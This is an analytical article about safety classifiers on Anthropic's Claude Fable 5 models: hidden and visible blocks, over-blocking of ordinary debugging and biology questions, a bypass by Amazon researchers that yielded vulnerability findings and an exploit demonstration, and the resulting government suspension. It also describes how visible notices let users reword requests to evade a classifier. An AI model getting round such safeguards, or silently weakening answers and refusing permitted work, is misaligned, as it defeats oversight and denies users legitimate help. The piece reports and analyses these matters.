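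AI safety researchers also had reason to worry, since much of their work is training and testing language models. Understanding AI mentions fears that the limits would obstruct academic benchmarking and public-interest AI research. A researcher measuring how well Fable does AI research could have unknowingly published results for a deliberately weakened model. Critics mostly attacked the policy and gave few confirmed examples of weakened answers, but because the safeguard was hidden, such examples would be hard to find even if they were common.

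Anthropic gave way within two days, announcing late on 10 June that it would make these safeguards visible. It published a revised system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity, and API developers would receive a reason for the refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, warning that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined these classifiers for new threats.

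Anthropic did not explain why the change would cause more false positives, but there is a plausible reason. With a visible notice, people can see which requests set off the classifier, so anyone trying to get around it can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. To prevent that, Anthropic would need a wider safety margin around the requests it wants to block. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because people can learn much less from it.

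Anthropic had probably chosen the option that interfered with the fewest requests, but it underestimated how much users would mind not knowing when it had interfered. Anyone working on AI would have had to wonder whether interference had caused each disappointing answer, and that group was far larger than the 0.1% of organisations Anthropic expected to affect. A visible block is more of a nuisance, but a user who sees it can complain or try another model.

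### Was Opus the real alternative?

People who defend the launch argue that, until Anthropic had better classifiers, the realistic alternative was Opus 4.8 for every request, because the company was not going to sell the unrestricted model to everyone. On this view, a user who gets Opus in 5% of sessions has lost nothing and has a better model for the other 95%. Anyone who found the blocks annoying could keep using Opus 4.8 directly, at half the price per token.

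This argument works well for Anthropic's own apps, where Opus answered automatically. It is weaker for developers who used the API without a fallback and got no answer. The exam-question tester also got no answer in Claude Code. These users could have avoided the problem by staying with Opus, but many would have learned that only after a block interrupted their work.

Many critics instead compared Fable 5 with a version that had more accurate classifiers. Blocking "What is protein?" did nothing to prevent an attack. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", and a company spokesperson acknowledged to The Register that they were too strict. Anthropic's defence is that better classifiers would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. That estimate seems credible, given that Anthropic spent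 several weeks that summer rewriting the rules for its biology classifier and retraining it. The delay would have hurt programmers and office workers more than biologists, who could barely use Fable for their work anyway.

Other critics objected to requests being blocked on purpose, because they did not want Anthropic deciding who may use the model for what. Better classifiers or a low rate of interventions would not answer that objection. Reece (2026) quotes the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who called the restrictions on language-model research and medical questions "deeply wrong" and pointed out that Anthropic had itself built on open research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase its lead. After the reversal, the software developer Simon Willison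 welcomed the end of the hidden limits but thought it would be much better to drop the restrictions on AI development entirely.

*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, takes a narrower position. It describes the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights to impose. Its serious complaint is about the hidden filters. The comparison with Opus doesn't help Anthropic here, because users who received a weakened answer from Fable did not get Opus 4.8 instead and were not told to switch.

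## Why was more ordinary coding blocked from July 2026?

Most complaints in June were about biology. More ordinary coding was blocked from July, when Fable 5 returned from its suspension with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier in response to a report from Amazon, one of its largest investors.

### From a bypass to a ban

In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day, adding that other companies' models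 were a concern too. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

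Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

The bypass was probably not the only cause. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls after Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview and before Fable 5 came out. An official also told Axios that other companies' models were less capable than Mythos, so the administration did not regard them as national security threats. The same bypass in a competitor's model might therefore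 have led only to a repair.

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

### What the new classifier was for

During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution.

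That conclusion served Anthropic's interests, but it also had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't rule out that the same method could have produced something worse, which was what worried officials.

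Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier, so it doesn't show what share of all attacks the safeguards stop. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about Fable 5, but it also suggests that the original safeguards were not badly broken.

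Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". This is hard to avoid because people look for security flaws and ordinary bugs in much the same way, by reading code and working out how it could go wrong. For example, a developer who wants to stop a program crashing on long passwords needs an answer that describes the flaw, and a classifier trained to stop Fable from identifying flaws may well block that answer.

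### Mercor's re-test

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier would flag. The closest thing to a before-and-after experiment comes from Mercor, a company that tests AI models and licenses data written by professionals. It ran Fable 5 on its programming benchmark, APEX-SWE, shortly before the June launch and again after the model's return.

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* describes 200 tasks of two kinds. In Integration tasks, a model builds a system that connects several services. In Observability tasks, it diagnoses and repairs a fault using logs and other records like those a live system produces. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it completes on a single attempt. Mercor also ran APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in law, investment banking and consulting. The June programming scores below come from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE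 with a 20-point lead* (2026), and the rest from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Test | Before the suspension | After the return | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, all tasks | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Mercor gives the June score on APEX-SWE a margin of error of about six points either way. If the July margin was similar, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of almost 11 points. The fall was also in Observability tasks, where the new classifier would be expected to cause trouble, because they consist of finding out what is wrong with a program, while Integration tasks mostly involve building one. Anthropic's classification of cybersecurity requests lists debugging as benign, so blocks on these tasks would be mistakes by its own standards.

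The size of the fall is harder to explain. In June, Opus 4.8 scored about 26 points lower than Fable 5 on Observability. If Opus took over the blocked tasks and did as well on them as on the others, the classifier would have had to block about three quarters of all Observability tasks to cause the whole drop (19.3 ÷ 26 ≈ 74%), a remarkably high rate for ordinary debugging. If blocked tasks instead counted as failures, as they could when a developer has not set up a fallback, a rate of about 28% would be enough (19.3 ÷ 69.7). Mercor published no count of fallbacks, so outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the real one.

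The only figures on this point suggest that switching to Opus partway through a task does no more damage than using Opus from the start, even though Opus has to continue work that another model planned. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 17.6% on the long tasks of Agents' Last Exam where the safeguards diverted Fable 5's work to Opus, compared with 15.8% for Opus working alone. The comparison is rough because the two rates cover different sets of tasks.

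Something other than the July classifier may have caused part of the drop:

- **Early access.** Mercor ran the June test before the launch. If Anthropic gave early testers looser safeguards, some of the loss dates from the launch itself. Artificial Analysis also tested the model early and did see fallbacks, so at least one early tester had working classifiers.
- **The limits on AI development.** Anthropic made these visible between Mercor's two tests and warned that they would cause more false positives. They probably affected few of the tasks, since finding a fault in a live system seldom involves building a language model.
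- **Changes to the test.** Mercor's June article gives Fable 5 a score of 45.0% on APEX-Agents, with an average of 22.6 steps per task. Its July article gives the same original model 43.6% and 14.3 steps, so Mercor must have changed its settings or its scoring. The June scores on APEX-SWE are the same in both articles, but so is Opus 4.8's 45.3%, which suggests that Mercor did not run Opus again. A fresh run of Opus would have shown whether the test itself had become harder.

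A temporary fault is unlikely, because Fable 5 still scores only 54.2% on Observability in Mercor's later leaderboard. The new classifier is the best explanation for much of the decline, but the 10.7-point drop is not a reliable measure of its effect.

The steady score on APEX-Agents is weak evidence for Mercor's conclusion that the classifier does not affect professional-services work. Opus 4.8 had scored 42.5% on that benchmark in June, only 2.5 points below Fable 5, so the score would have barely moved even if Opus had taken over half the tasks. The conclusion is probably still right, mainly because the tasks involve contracts and financial models, and the classifier is designed for cybersecurity.

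Even with the stricter safeguards, the July version of Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points overall on APEX-SWE and kept first place. Its lead in debugging, however, shrank from about 26 points to about 7.

### Why Anthropic would rather block too much

The bypass took Anthropic's two best models off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion and was preparing to go public, and Herrera and Nolan describe the export controls as an existential threat to the company. A mistaken block delays a programmer by a few minutes or leads to a somewhat worse answer. Thousands of these blocks may add up to a large loss, but it is spread over people who have no reason to know about one another and can't shut down the product.

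The threat of another ban remained after Fable 5 returned. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the controls, reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, including those to work with the government on protocols for future models and to tell it about malicious activity. An Anthropic engineer deciding how strict to make a classifier would know that one more embarrassing bypass could lead to another ban, a worse outcome than some angry posts about a thousand more blocked debugging sessions.

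Anthropic's plans for the return reflect that difference. The company announced a program for security researchers to report bypasses and a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For people whose harmless requests were blocked, it promised to keep refining the classifier.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for how severe jailbreaks are with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion, so a shared scale could have given officials a reason to wait. But none of the criteria measures how many harmless requests a fix would block, so a company could follow the scale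 and still block too many of them.

Government pressure can't explain all of Anthropic's caution, since the company had chosen an unusually wide safety margin before anyone in Washington complained. Mistaken blocks can drive away dissatisfied customers, but those losses build up slowly, whereas the ban took effect within hours.

### Was the ban justified?

Officials had some good reasons to act. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted had got past those safeguards. Sacks argued that a bypass which lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would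 deploy the models. A suspension is also easier to undo than a major cyberattack, and nobody could establish in an afternoon how far the bypass reached.

Many security professionals thought the ban did more harm than the bypass. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. Stamos argued that Fable 5 could demonstrate individual flaws, which helps defenders understand them, but that only the Mythos models could turn these demonstrations into fully automated attacks. Attackers could get the same kind of demonstrations from models that the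 government had not banned.

The letter also had critics, including some opponents of the ban. SC Media reports that the security veteran Davi Ottenheimer accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. His point weakens the letter's claims about Mythos 5, but not those about Fable 5, which had been sold to the public.

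The order also received little review for a decision of this size. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that no other agencies had formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a review might have included giving the same task to a weaker model. A pause of a few days to run that test would have been easy to defend. The case for more than two weeks depends on the bypass working beyond Amazon's examples, and Anthropic, which reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, reported no sign that it did.

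The classifier is easier to defend than the ban, because it helped to bring back a model that was still better than the alternative. If Anthropic's analysis is correct, the classifier did little for security, since it stopped Fable 5 from doing something that Haiku 4.5 would do for anyone. Its main benefit was probably political, and it got in the way of people debugging their own software. Two months later, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which is much of what the July classifier had been trained to prevent.

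## What did Anthropic change in the biology and cybersecurity safeguards?

Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which had caused most of the complaints in June, before letting Fable search source code. It added the retrained classifier to Fable 5 on 7 August 2026 and to Fable 5.1 in September. It introduced the cybersecurity changes with Fable 5.1.

### Retraining the biology classifier

At launch, Anthropic wanted the classifier to block almost all biology, so the classifier's constitution, the written list of what to block and allow, probably contained little about harmless biology. Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the list to "carve out benign uses in detail". It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, produced new training data from the revised list, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still blocked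 harmful requests and dual-use research.

The added detail matters because a language model writes training examples for each entry on the list. If one broad entry blocks biology, the blocked examples will be full of ordinary words such as "cell" and "protein", and a classifier can do well in training just by reacting to those words. If the list also allows reading a blood test or revising for an exam, the same words appear in many harmless examples, so the classifier has to rely on something more specific, such as whether the user wants instructions for making a dangerous substance.

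Outside experts can help because people who write rules about weapons may not know what ordinary medical work involves. A doctor could tell them that questions about lethal doses come up in routine prescribing. Anthropic did not name the experts, so readers can't tell whether they included practising doctors or teachers.

The final check is the hardest step to assess. Anthropic says the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use material, which leaves room for some misses. It published no figures for how many.

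### What users can now ask

Anthropic expected far fewer blocks on questions about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and said that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. A patient who asks what a low iron reading on a blood test means should now get an answer from Fable, as should a student with a biology question about giraffes. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so the update did little to help professional biologists.

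*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) calls the change "a rewrite, not a removal" and quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The article came out on the day of the update, too early to show how well the new classifier worked, but it describes how the old one stopped some users' sessions partway through a task because of a harmless request.

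Some questions fall under both an allowed subject and a blocked one. A medical student revising for a virology exam is asking about coursework, but also about viruses. A doctor treating a farm worker for pesticide poisoning has a clinical question about toxicology, and some pesticides act on the nervous system in the same way as nerve agents. Anthropic has not said how it wants the classifier to treat such cases.

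### Why the user's purpose is a poor guide

Anthropic uses two medical examples to explain why it can't simply allow beneficial research. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom, and they make live vaccines by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Advice on purifying a toxin or growing a virus would be useful for this work, but also for making a weapon.

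If a classifier took account of the user's stated purpose, a weapons developer could get past it by claiming to work on a vaccine. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors already know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. Those programs employ their own scientists, so the assessment doesn't show that they need Fable, but it does suggest that expertise and a plausible research purpose are weak evidence of good intentions.

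The August update works around this problem. Someone asking about captopril's side effects doesn't need to know how to isolate venom, and a parent asking whether a live vaccine is safe for a child with a weak immune system doesn't need instructions for growing a virus. Questions about using a medicine differ enough from questions about making one that a classifier can learn to separate them, whatever the user's motives. Since far more people take medicines than develop them, Anthropic could remove most of the annoyance while still blocking the hard cases.

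Anthropic made no further change to the biology safeguards for Fable 5.1, which the System Card says are the same as Fable 5's. This must mean the August version, since Anthropic credits both models with the improvement in its announcement. The new model is more capable in biology, which would normally justify a wider safety margin. Anthropic kept the existing safeguards because it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model still fell short of the next risk tier in its safety policy.

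### Source code and binaries

In cybersecurity, Anthropic now allows anyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its classifiers still block the same search in compiled binaries.

Source code is the text that programmers write. For many programs, a tool called a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor. The translation usually removes the programmer's comments and many of the names that explain what each part does, so a binary is much harder for a person to understand. Companies that sell closed software normally give customers the binary but not the source code.

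The kind of code a user supplies is a clue to who the user is. People with the source code of a closed product are mostly its developers, who can fix any flaws they find, while an attacker usually has only the binary. For example, Anthropic says the Government of Alberta, a defender with access to source code, has used Claude Code with Opus and Sonnet models since 2025 to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own systems.

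Anthropic had already introduced this rule on 24 July with Claude Opus 5. In that model's system card, Anthropic describes finding bugs as a core part of developing secure software and argues that professional engineers and hobbyists will release fewer new vulnerabilities if they can use Opus 5 to look for them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, called the permission "a key improvement".

Opus 5 was a less risky model to start with. Anthropic reported that it came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but was far behind at exploiting them. Opus 5 compares similarly with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. When Anthropic tested both models on open-source programs with the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 at least crashed the program in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took over the program's flow of instructions, the most serious result in the test,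 on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5.

These results help explain why Anthropic could extend the rule to Fable. In July, Anthropic was trying to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Once Opus 5 was on sale, blocking source code searches on Fable protected very little, because Opus 5 was allowed to do them and was about as successful. An attacker could use Opus 5 instead at half the price.

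The new rule is also easier to apply, since a classifier can often see whether a user has supplied source code or a binary.

One weakness of the comparison with Opus 5 is that Anthropic itself releases some of the models that set the standard. Each time it allows an activity on one model, it becomes easier to argue that allowing it on the next adds no danger. That argument works only while the models are about equally good at finding flaws, including difficult ones, and by November the newer models were better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.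 Under the July rule, Anthropic would have wanted to block Fable from finding bugs like those.

### How far the permission goes

Besides pointing out a flaw, Fable 5.1 is allowed to write an input that demonstrates it, according to Anthropic's description of tests by an outside company. For the program that crashes on long passwords, this would be a password long enough to crash it. Developers need such inputs to confirm that a flaw is real and to check that a repair works. The safeguards are still meant to block requests for an exploit.

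The permission comes close to what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June, which Anthropic had called routine defensive work.

### Open-source software

Access to source code distinguishes defenders from attackers only for closed products. Anyone, including attackers, can download the code of open-source software, and much of the world's software depends on open-source components.

Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021, illustrates the risk of letting users search source code for vulnerabilities. It was in Log4j, an open-source tool that many programs use to record their activity. When Anthropic explained its scale for jailbreaks in July, it imagined someone using a jailbroken model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could, and treated this as much more serious than finding the flaw today. Under the September rule, a user would not need a jailbreak to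 search Log4j's source code with Fable 5.1. The block on writing exploits would still apply, but it helps less with a flaw like Log4Shell, which was easy to exploit once people knew about it.

Anthropic argues that responsible disclosure favours defenders, and the US government has long held the same position. The argument is weaker as a reason to let everyone search for flaws, because an attacker who finds one with Fable will not report it.

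For open-source software, a better defence of the rule is that maintainers can search their code for bugs before attackers do. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who says that each round of searching Firefox with Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs. If that is typical, an attacker who searches the same code later will find less. But Grinstead also says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had achieved, so maintainers have to search again whenever a better model comes out. Mozilla has engineers for this and works directly with Anthropic, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may never run the search.

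Even so, allowing the search seems better than blocking it. Blocking it on Fable would also stop the volunteer, and an attacker could use Opus 5 instead. But the rule does little to separate attackers from defenders here, and its benefits depend on how quickly maintainers find and repair flaws.

### A defender without the source code

The rule can also block people who are clearly defenders. Suppose a hospital wants to check a remote-access device for vulnerabilities before connecting it to its network, and the manufacturer supplies only the binary. If the hospital's security team asks Fable 5.1 to search the binary, the classifier should block the request. A criminal planning to break into hospitals that use the device could buy one and make a request that looks identical.

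Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary, but it still blocks them because it considers the technique more common among attackers. It is less clear whether that is true of Fable's users, since security researchers often examine binaries and Anthropic has not published how many of these requests come from each group.

How much the block harms the hospital depends on the manufacturer. A responsible manufacturer can search its own source code with Fable 5.1 and release a fix, which may work better than having every customer examine the binary. If the manufacturer ignores security or has gone out of business, nobody with the source code is looking for flaws, and the hospital's own search would have been especially valuable.

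The hospital could apply for looser safeguards, but these may not cover every case. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, limits verified access to an organisation's "own code, products, and infrastructure". That probably includes a device already on the hospital's network, but it may not include one the hospital is only thinking of buying.

Anthropic also warns on its October help page that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models. In July, it had listed taking malware apart as benign work that it did not intend to block. The rule about binaries may be one reason for the interruptions. Malware often comes as a binary, and an analyst who asks how it works, or whether it has a weakness that defenders could use against it, makes requests much like those of someone searching a commercial program for flaws.

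Decompilers, which are common tools that turn a binary back into approximate source code, also blur the distinction. Anthropic probably tries to treat decompiled code as a binary, because the block on binaries would have little effect if decompiled code counted as ordinary source code. The classifier would then have to recognise decompiled code by its style, such as variable names that no programmer would choose, and could sometimes misclassify badly written source code as decompiled.

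Anthropic tested whether its classifiers can distinguish searches for vulnerabilities in source code from searches in binaries. It took real conversations that its probes had flagged as vulnerability discovery and had a language model grade them. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 blocked far fewer source code searches than Fable 5, while its block rate for binaries was only slightly lower. Fable 5.1 performed about as well as Opus 5. The slightly lower rate for binaries suggests that allowing source code searches also lets through a few binary searches, at least when the classifier has to infer the kind of search from the conversation.

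### Fewer blocks on routine defence

Anthropic also reduced blocks on security work that it had never meant to stop. Anthropic names several kinds:

- **Secure coding** means writing software so that attackers can't misuse it, for example by making sure a login form can't pass hidden commands to a database.
- **Patching** means repairing a vulnerability that someone has already identified.
- **Incident response and containment** cover the work after a break-in, such as reading logs to see what the intruder did and cutting off the affected computers.
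- **Defensive configuration** includes tasks such as setting the rules of a firewall, which controls the traffic that can enter a network.

Professionals had complained about blocks on this kind of work. SecurityBrief US quotes one who found that terms such as "CVEs" and "impact analysis" often triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 in tests of Fable 5. CVEs are public reference numbers for known vulnerabilities, and impact analysis here means working out which systems a vulnerability affects. It is hard to discuss a patch without using these terms. The professional thought Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and found far more blocks than that. But Anthropic's figure of under 5% was an average over all kinds of sessions, so a security team should have expected a higher rate.

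Anthropic links this improvement to its new policy without explaining how, but the safety margin is a likely explanation. Much debugging and patching probably fell within the margin because they resemble a search for vulnerabilities. Now that Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, an attacker gains nothing by disguising such a search as debugging, so Anthropic no longer needs that part of the margin. The developer whose program crashes on long passwords also benefits, because Fable 5.1 may describe the flaw even if the classifier mistakes the request for a search.

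To measure the change, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations with two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. Sampling from older models was sensible because Fable 5's users may have stopped asking for help with security after a few blocks, which would have made the problem look smaller than it was.

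Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers still interrupt people less often than Fable 5.1's. When Opus 5 launched, Anthropic expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's (a separate figure from the 85% for biology). Fable 5.1's reduction is around 60%, so it would intervene almost three times as often as Opus 5 (40 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.7) if the two estimates are comparable. Both models have the same rule about source code and binaries, so most of that difference probably comes from Fable 5.1's wider safety margin.

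### How the two fields compare

Anthropic used a different mix of better classifiers, moved boundaries and new policy in each field.

| Change | Better classifier | Boundary | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday biology and medicine | Yes, according to Anthropic | Moved to allow more | Same subjects guarded |
| Searching source code | Not necessary | Follows the new policy | Now allowed |
| Routine cyber defence | Possibly | Probably moved to allow more | Already allowed, but helped by the new rule on source code |

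In biology, Anthropic still wants to block the same subjects. The diagram it published with the August update shows the boundary for blocking moving towards the harmful end, so Fable answers many questions that used to fall within the safety margin.

Anthropic regarded the blocks on everyday biology questions as false positives from the start and said they were a temporary drawback of releasing the model early. Rewriting the constitution was therefore less clearly a policy change than the cybersecurity update, even though the launch version blocked nearly all biology on purpose. In cybersecurity, Anthropic wanted in July to stop Fable from finding the hardest vulnerabilities, but in September it allowed the model to search source code for vulnerabilities and announced no exception for the hardest ones.

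Recall figures for the old and new classifiers would help outsiders judge the biology update. They wouldn't show whether the source-code rule is wise, which depends on whether developers repair more flaws with Fable's help than attackers exploit.

There are good reasons to be more permissive in cybersecurity than in biology. A developer who finds a software flaw can often fix it within days and send the fix to every user. If someone discovers a new way to make a virus more dangerous, a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Anthropic also had a generally available model that was about as good as Fable at finding software flaws, whereas it believed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biology capabilities unavailable anywhere else.

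Anthropic reduced blocks again with Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. It still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, so the reduction probably came more from better classifiers or smaller margins than from another large policy change.

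## How large is the reduction, and how was it measured?

In the September announcement, Anthropic said that cybersecurity false positives and interventions per session in Claude Code both fell by 60%. Interventions include blocks that Anthropic wants, so a 60% cut in false positives would normally reduce total interventions by less than 60%.

### False positives and interventions

Suppose the old safeguards intervened 50 times in a group of sessions, and that 30 of those interventions were false positives while the other 20 stopped requests that Anthropic meant to stop. Cutting the false positives by 60% would remove 18 interventions and leave 32, a fall of only 36% in the total. Cutting the total by 60% through better accuracy alone would require eliminating all 30 false positives.

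Both versions of the figure can be right if nearly all the old interventions were false positives. They can also both be right if the intended blocks fell by a similar proportion, which a policy change could achieve. Suppose 12 of the 20 intended blocks were on searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5.1 now allows:

| Invented example | Old safeguards | Better accuracy only | Better accuracy and the new rule |
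|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Intended blocks | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| All interventions | 50 | 32 | 20 |
| Fall in interventions | | 36% | 60% |

Anthropic may be counting the old blocks on source-code searches as false positives, because it credits the new rule with part of the fall in them. Under the September policy, the old safeguards in the example made 42 mistakes (30 + 12) and the new ones make 12, a fall of 71%. Under the old policy, the fall is 60%. The reduction therefore depends on which policy defines a mistake, and Anthropic doesn't specify one in the announcement.

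The per-session figure is more useful to customers because anyone can count interventions without deciding which were justified. But it is an average across Claude Code users, whose work varies a lot. A developer who often checks source code for flaws should see a reduction larger than 60%, while someone whose job is writing exploits may see almost none, because Anthropic still intends to block that work.

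An average can also fall a long way while most of the affected sessions stay the same. For example, out of 100 sessions, one long session might have 41 interventions and nine others might have one each. If new safeguards cut the long session's interventions to 11 and change nothing else, the average falls by 60%, from 0.5 to 0.2 interventions per session, but the same ten sessions still get interrupted.

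The comparison also depends on how much the model writes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 with both at maximum effort. More text gives the classifiers more chances to intervene. If Anthropic compared real sessions on the two models, its classifiers may have improved by more than 60% for a given amount of text. If it ran the old and new classifiers on the same recorded conversations, users of the wordier new model might see a reduction smaller than 60%. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement which method it used. It wrote that users "can expect" the reduction, which is a forecast, since the model went on sale that day.

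### Which version of Fable 5?

Fable 5 had two sets of cybersecurity safeguards, the original set from June and a stricter one from July. In the announcement, Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably refers to the July set, still in use at the end of August. The System Card compares false positives with those of Fable 5 "at launch", which probably refers to the June set.

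The choice matters because Anthropic had warned that the July classifier would flag more harmless requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safeguards intervened 10 times per 100 sessions in June and 20 times in July. A 60% cut from the July rate leaves 8 interventions, which is only 20% below June. If the July rate had been 25, the same cut would bring it back to 10. If it had been higher than 25, the safeguards would intervene more often on Fable 5.1 than they did on the original Fable 5.

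Anthropic never published the size of the July increase. In Mercor's re-test, Fable 5's debugging score fell sharply after the model's return, which suggests that the increase was large for at least some kinds of programming. A developer who gave up on Fable 5 in June may therefore notice less improvement than one who used it all summer.

According to the System Card, Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to make significantly fewer mistakes than even the more lenient of the two earlier versions, if "at launch" means June. The System Card gives no percentage for this expected improvement, so the 60% may apply only to the comparison with July.

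The biology figure has a clearer baseline because Anthropic compares the current biology safeguards with those that launched with Fable 5, and the July change concerned cybersecurity.

### What does the 85% cover?

In August, Anthropic reported that its update had reduced "biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across our product surfaces" in its own testing. That figure covers every biology request that goes to a weaker model, harmless or not. In September, Anthropic applied the same percentage only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions without limiting the figure to benign or elementary ones, which is closer to Anthropic's August statement.

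The two biology statements differ in the same way as the two cybersecurity ones. Suppose the launch version produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on research that Anthropic still wants to block. Cutting the everyday fallbacks by 85% removes 765 of them. If the research fallbacks stay at 100, the total falls by 76.5%, to 235. For the total to fall by 85%, the everyday fallbacks would have to fall by about 94%, from 900 to 50.

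Both statements can be roughly true if research requests made up very little of the total, or if the new classifier lets through some research requests that the old one blocked.

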